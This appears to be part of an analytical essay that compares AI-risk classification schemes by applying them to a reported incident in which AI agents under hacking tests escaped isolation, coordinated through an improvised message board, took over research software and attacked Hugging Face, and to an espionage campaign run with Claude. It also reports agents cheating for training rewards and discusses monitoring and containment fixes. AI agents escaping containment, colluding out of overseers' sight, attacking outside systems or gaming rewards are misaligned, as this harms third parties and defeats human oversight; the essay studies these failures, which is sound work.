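Calling the failure "organisational" doesn't specify what kind of failure it was. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies may drift towards disaster without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. It describes how people come to treat a warning sign as normal when nothing terrible follows it.

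OpenAI's record partly fits this. Its staff saw odd behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. But a warning sign becomes normal only if the same people keep seeing it. OpenAI says one team saw the message board in May and the leaders responding in July did not grasp its importance. If so, part of the problem was that information did not reach the people who needed it. Regular reports between teams could fix that, but would do little if leaders had seen every warning and stopped worrying.

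The claim that such drift involves no negligence is also too strong, because a person can be negligent without noticing a danger. A court might find staff negligent for gradually getting used to a warning sign.

Pressure from competitors may have influenced OpenAI. It resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its research software, which looks hasty. But neither OpenAI nor METR reports that competition affected the decision, and METR did not investigate whether it did. The breaches at other companies suggest a common cause. This could be competition, or it could be that everyone tests hacking ability in a similar way, with safeguards off and imperfect isolation. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body with no models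 to sell, so this kind of problem does not seem to require commercial pressure on the tester.

Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) tries to describe the conditions behind both categories. Kilian divides structural risks into three related kinds. The first two correspond to the effects that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, of existing conditions on AI and of AI on those conditions. The third consists of harmful feedback loops between the two.

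Any pressure on OpenAI to test quickly would belong to the first kind. The second kind covers the attack's effects on everyone else. OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to use groups of cooperating agents deliberately, and advises organisations to use more AI in their own defence. That could create a loop of the third kind. Defenders would want agents that are better at finding flaws, developers would have to test those agents, and each test would give them another chance to escape.

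The loop is a disputable prediction, since better defences may also make escapes rarer. There is stronger evidence for a smaller loop. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that the more serious kinds of cheating became more common as training went on. But that loop ran inside one company, which could have ended it, so it was not structural in this sense.

Kilian's approach is also the only one here that puts the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face attack side by side. Only the espionage campaign was misuse, but both showed that AI could do most of the work in a serious break-in. The approach is much less useful for finding out who decided to resume the tests on 7 July.

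### Classifying by questions

One can ask a fixed set of questions about each case instead of naming kinds of risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines 74 earlier classifications into a database of 1,725 risks, last updated in March 2026. Its first classification sorts each risk by which entity caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. A second sorts the risks by their effects, such as discrimination or misinformation.

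The espionage campaign is easy to place on the three axes. People caused it, they did so intentionally, and the model was already deployed. The attack on Hugging Face is difficult on all three:

- **Entity:** the agents decided to attack, so the answer could be "AI". But the database also has an "Other" category for risks that arise from interaction between people and AI, and OpenAI's decisions mattered too.
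- **Intent:** a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Breaking into Hugging Face was what the agents were trying to do, but for OpenAI it was an unexpected outcome of a test.
- **Timing:** OpenAI had not released the research model, which suggests "pre-deployment". GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so one could also choose "Other", which covers risks that span both phases.

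Each axis has two defensible answers, so careful coders could place the attack in any of eight positions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. Of the 1,480 risks with enough information to code, they put 21 per cent (about 310) in "Other", either because the earlier classification was unclear about the cause or because it described an interaction. They also found that only 7 per cent of the earlier classifications include risks from several AI systems interacting, the feature that made this attack so unusual.

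These shares describe what people have written about AI risk, not how often each kind of harm happens. If 30 authors mention a danger that has never occurred and two mention one that happens every week, the first danger takes up more of the database.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask about accountability. They want to know whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Their questions form a tree, and the first "no" settles the type:

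1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Their example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
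4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is type 4, "willful indifference".
5. Were the creators mainly acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is type 6, state weaponization.

Every case fits into some category, because each question allows only two answers. Critch and Russell point out that this does not make a classification useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also give every case a category, but it would not be useful.

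Critch and Russell designed the tree for harm on the scale of a whole society, which the Hugging Face attack probably did not reach. If we apply it anyway, the research model fits type 2 well. OpenAI had built it for internal use by a few people, and Critch and Russell's examples of type 2 include a "lab leak" and a research prototype that somebody unexpectedly repurposes. But OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol widely and tests its hacking ability because it might be dangerous, so the answers to the second and third questions are arguably yes, which would make that model's part in the attack type 4. Type 4 is "willful indifference", a harsh description of a company that had tried to isolate the agents, but the tree has no branch for developers who foresee a danger and take inadequate precautions.

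The espionage campaign raises a different problem, because Critch and Russell ask about the creators of the technology, and it is unclear who they are in this case. Anthropic created Claude, knew that people might use its models for hacking, and did not want them to. On that reading the case would be type 4, which leaves out the hackers. One could instead treat the hackers as the creators, because they built an attack tool around Claude, and the case would then be type 6. The tree therefore works best when the same people build and use a system, as OpenAI did in July.

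| Scheme | Attack on Hugging Face | Espionage campaign | What the scheme reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse or accident | Accident, if only people's intentions count | Misuse | Whether a person wanted the harm | The agents' reasoning and the earlier warnings |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Misuse | Whether the user or the AI was the adversary | OpenAI's decisions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI and organisational risk | Malicious use | The organisation as a source of danger | How the causes combined |
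| Slattery and colleagues | Up to eight positions | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Cause, intent and timing, each on its own | Differences between what the agents and the company intended |
| Critch and Russell | Type 2 for the research model, type 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Type 4 or type 6 | What the creators expected | Users, and precautions that fell short |
| Kilian | Possible structural causes and a feedback loop | A change in what attackers can do | Earlier pressures and later effects | Individual decisions |

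### Who was responsible?

Critch and Russell's questions are the best start for assigning responsibility, because they directly address what the creators expected. But the tree ends too early to show how much OpenAI was to blame. That also depends on what OpenAI did about the danger, which the legal scale from intent to accident captures better.

The classification depends on whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's. In late May one team knew that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June other staff knew about a message board and unusual network activity. The leaders who responded in July knew that agents had taken over part of the research software, but apparently not that hundreds of agents might cooperate. If everything these people knew counts, the company had good reason to expect that agents would break out again, and resuming the tests looks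 reckless. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, resuming them looks more like negligence. None of the six schemes accounts for knowledge divided among an organisation's members.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had seen trouble inside OpenAI's own systems, and a hacking test is supposed to produce some odd activity. The discovery on 5 July is harder to excuse, because by then agents had taken control of software that was part of their confinement.

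The attack was easier because some Hugging Face users had left their login details exposed online and the company's systems had undiscovered flaws. These facts may matter in a dispute about compensation, but they do not excuse OpenAI. The hackers deserve most of the blame for the espionage campaign, and "misuse" is a fair label for it as long as the label does not stop people from questioning Anthropic's safeguards.

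### What should change?

Google DeepMind's categories are much better for choosing a remedy, as their designers intended. Closing accounts and watching for suspicious customers can help against a campaign like the one Anthropic reported. Neither would have helped Hugging Face, because no hostile customer was directing the agents.

To address misalignment, OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It also found that its agents can become more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in this test when they run with the instructions and software that customers' models have. That may not be enough when so many agents run at once, because it took only one agent to find each way in. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established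 on the message board when the attack began soon joined it. If a hundredfold drop had applied to them, about five would still have joined.

Containment and monitoring are therefore necessary too. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of capable models in all tests where they use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company has also written clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Hendrycks and colleagues' separate category for organisations is useful here, because someone who had filed the case under misalignment alone might not have thought of these organisational changes.

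Leveson's account, which attributes accidents to missing controls, leads to much the same list without any classification. The people who could stop the test lacked feedback about what the agents were doing, and those who had some of that feedback did not stop it. Kroll and colleagues go further and recommend designing a system so that the dangerous condition cannot arise, which reduces the need for controls. OpenAI did this in one respect when it cut its test environments off from the shared software the agents had used as a message board.

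Removing the 198 tasks that no model had solved would have been an easy remedy, but it does not follow from any of the schemes. Since 93 per cent of the tasks under discussion were among those 198, removing them would have taken away much of the reason to cheat. This would not be a general solution, because developers need hard tests and often cannot tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

Whether OpenAI chose the right remedies depends on why its agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should examine whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned changes would address the root causes. METR's own investigation of this attack covered neither question, so the public has only OpenAI's diagnosis.

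### How many incidents were there?

Counting incidents needs a rule that different people would apply in the same way. Slattery and colleagues' axes come closest, because each risk gets exactly one value on each axis. But they built their database to sort descriptions of risks, and anyone using the axes to count real events would have to decide whose intent counts. Suppose a country records ten break-ins by AI agents in a year, six that people directed and four like the attack on Hugging Face. It would report six intentional break-ins if it counted only people's intentions, and ten if it also counted the agents' aims. Switching from the first rule to the second would raise the figure by 67 per cent with no change in the number of break-ins.

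The rule would also have to say what one incident is. The July attack could be a single incident, or 700 if each agent is counted separately. The rule would also have to say whether the events of May and June count as incidents. Kroll and colleagues distinguish harm from a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm. A database that records only harm would leave out the first message board, a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone outside OpenAI, although a regulator who had heard of it in May might have prevented the July attack.

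Entries also have to be open to revision. On 16 July, an honest coder would have marked the intent behind the attack as unknown. Someone who counted incidents that week and never updated the entries would have missed the most important fact about the attack.

None of the schemes works for all three of counting events, choosing remedies and assigning responsibility, and a better list of categories would probably not change that. Counting requires one label for each event, while a good remedy may have to address several causes at once. Assigning responsibility requires knowing what particular people knew and when, which coders cannot learn from a press release.

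An incident database could still support all three uses if it recorded the facts separately and assigned labels later. Each entry would record what the user, the deployer, the developer and the AI system each intended or had reason to expect, which safeguards were running, and who could have stopped the harm. A statistician could then apply one fixed rule to every entry, while an engineer or a court used the parts they needed. For the Hugging Face attack, most of those fields would have stayed empty until OpenAI opened its records, and a field for competitive pressure would still be empty.
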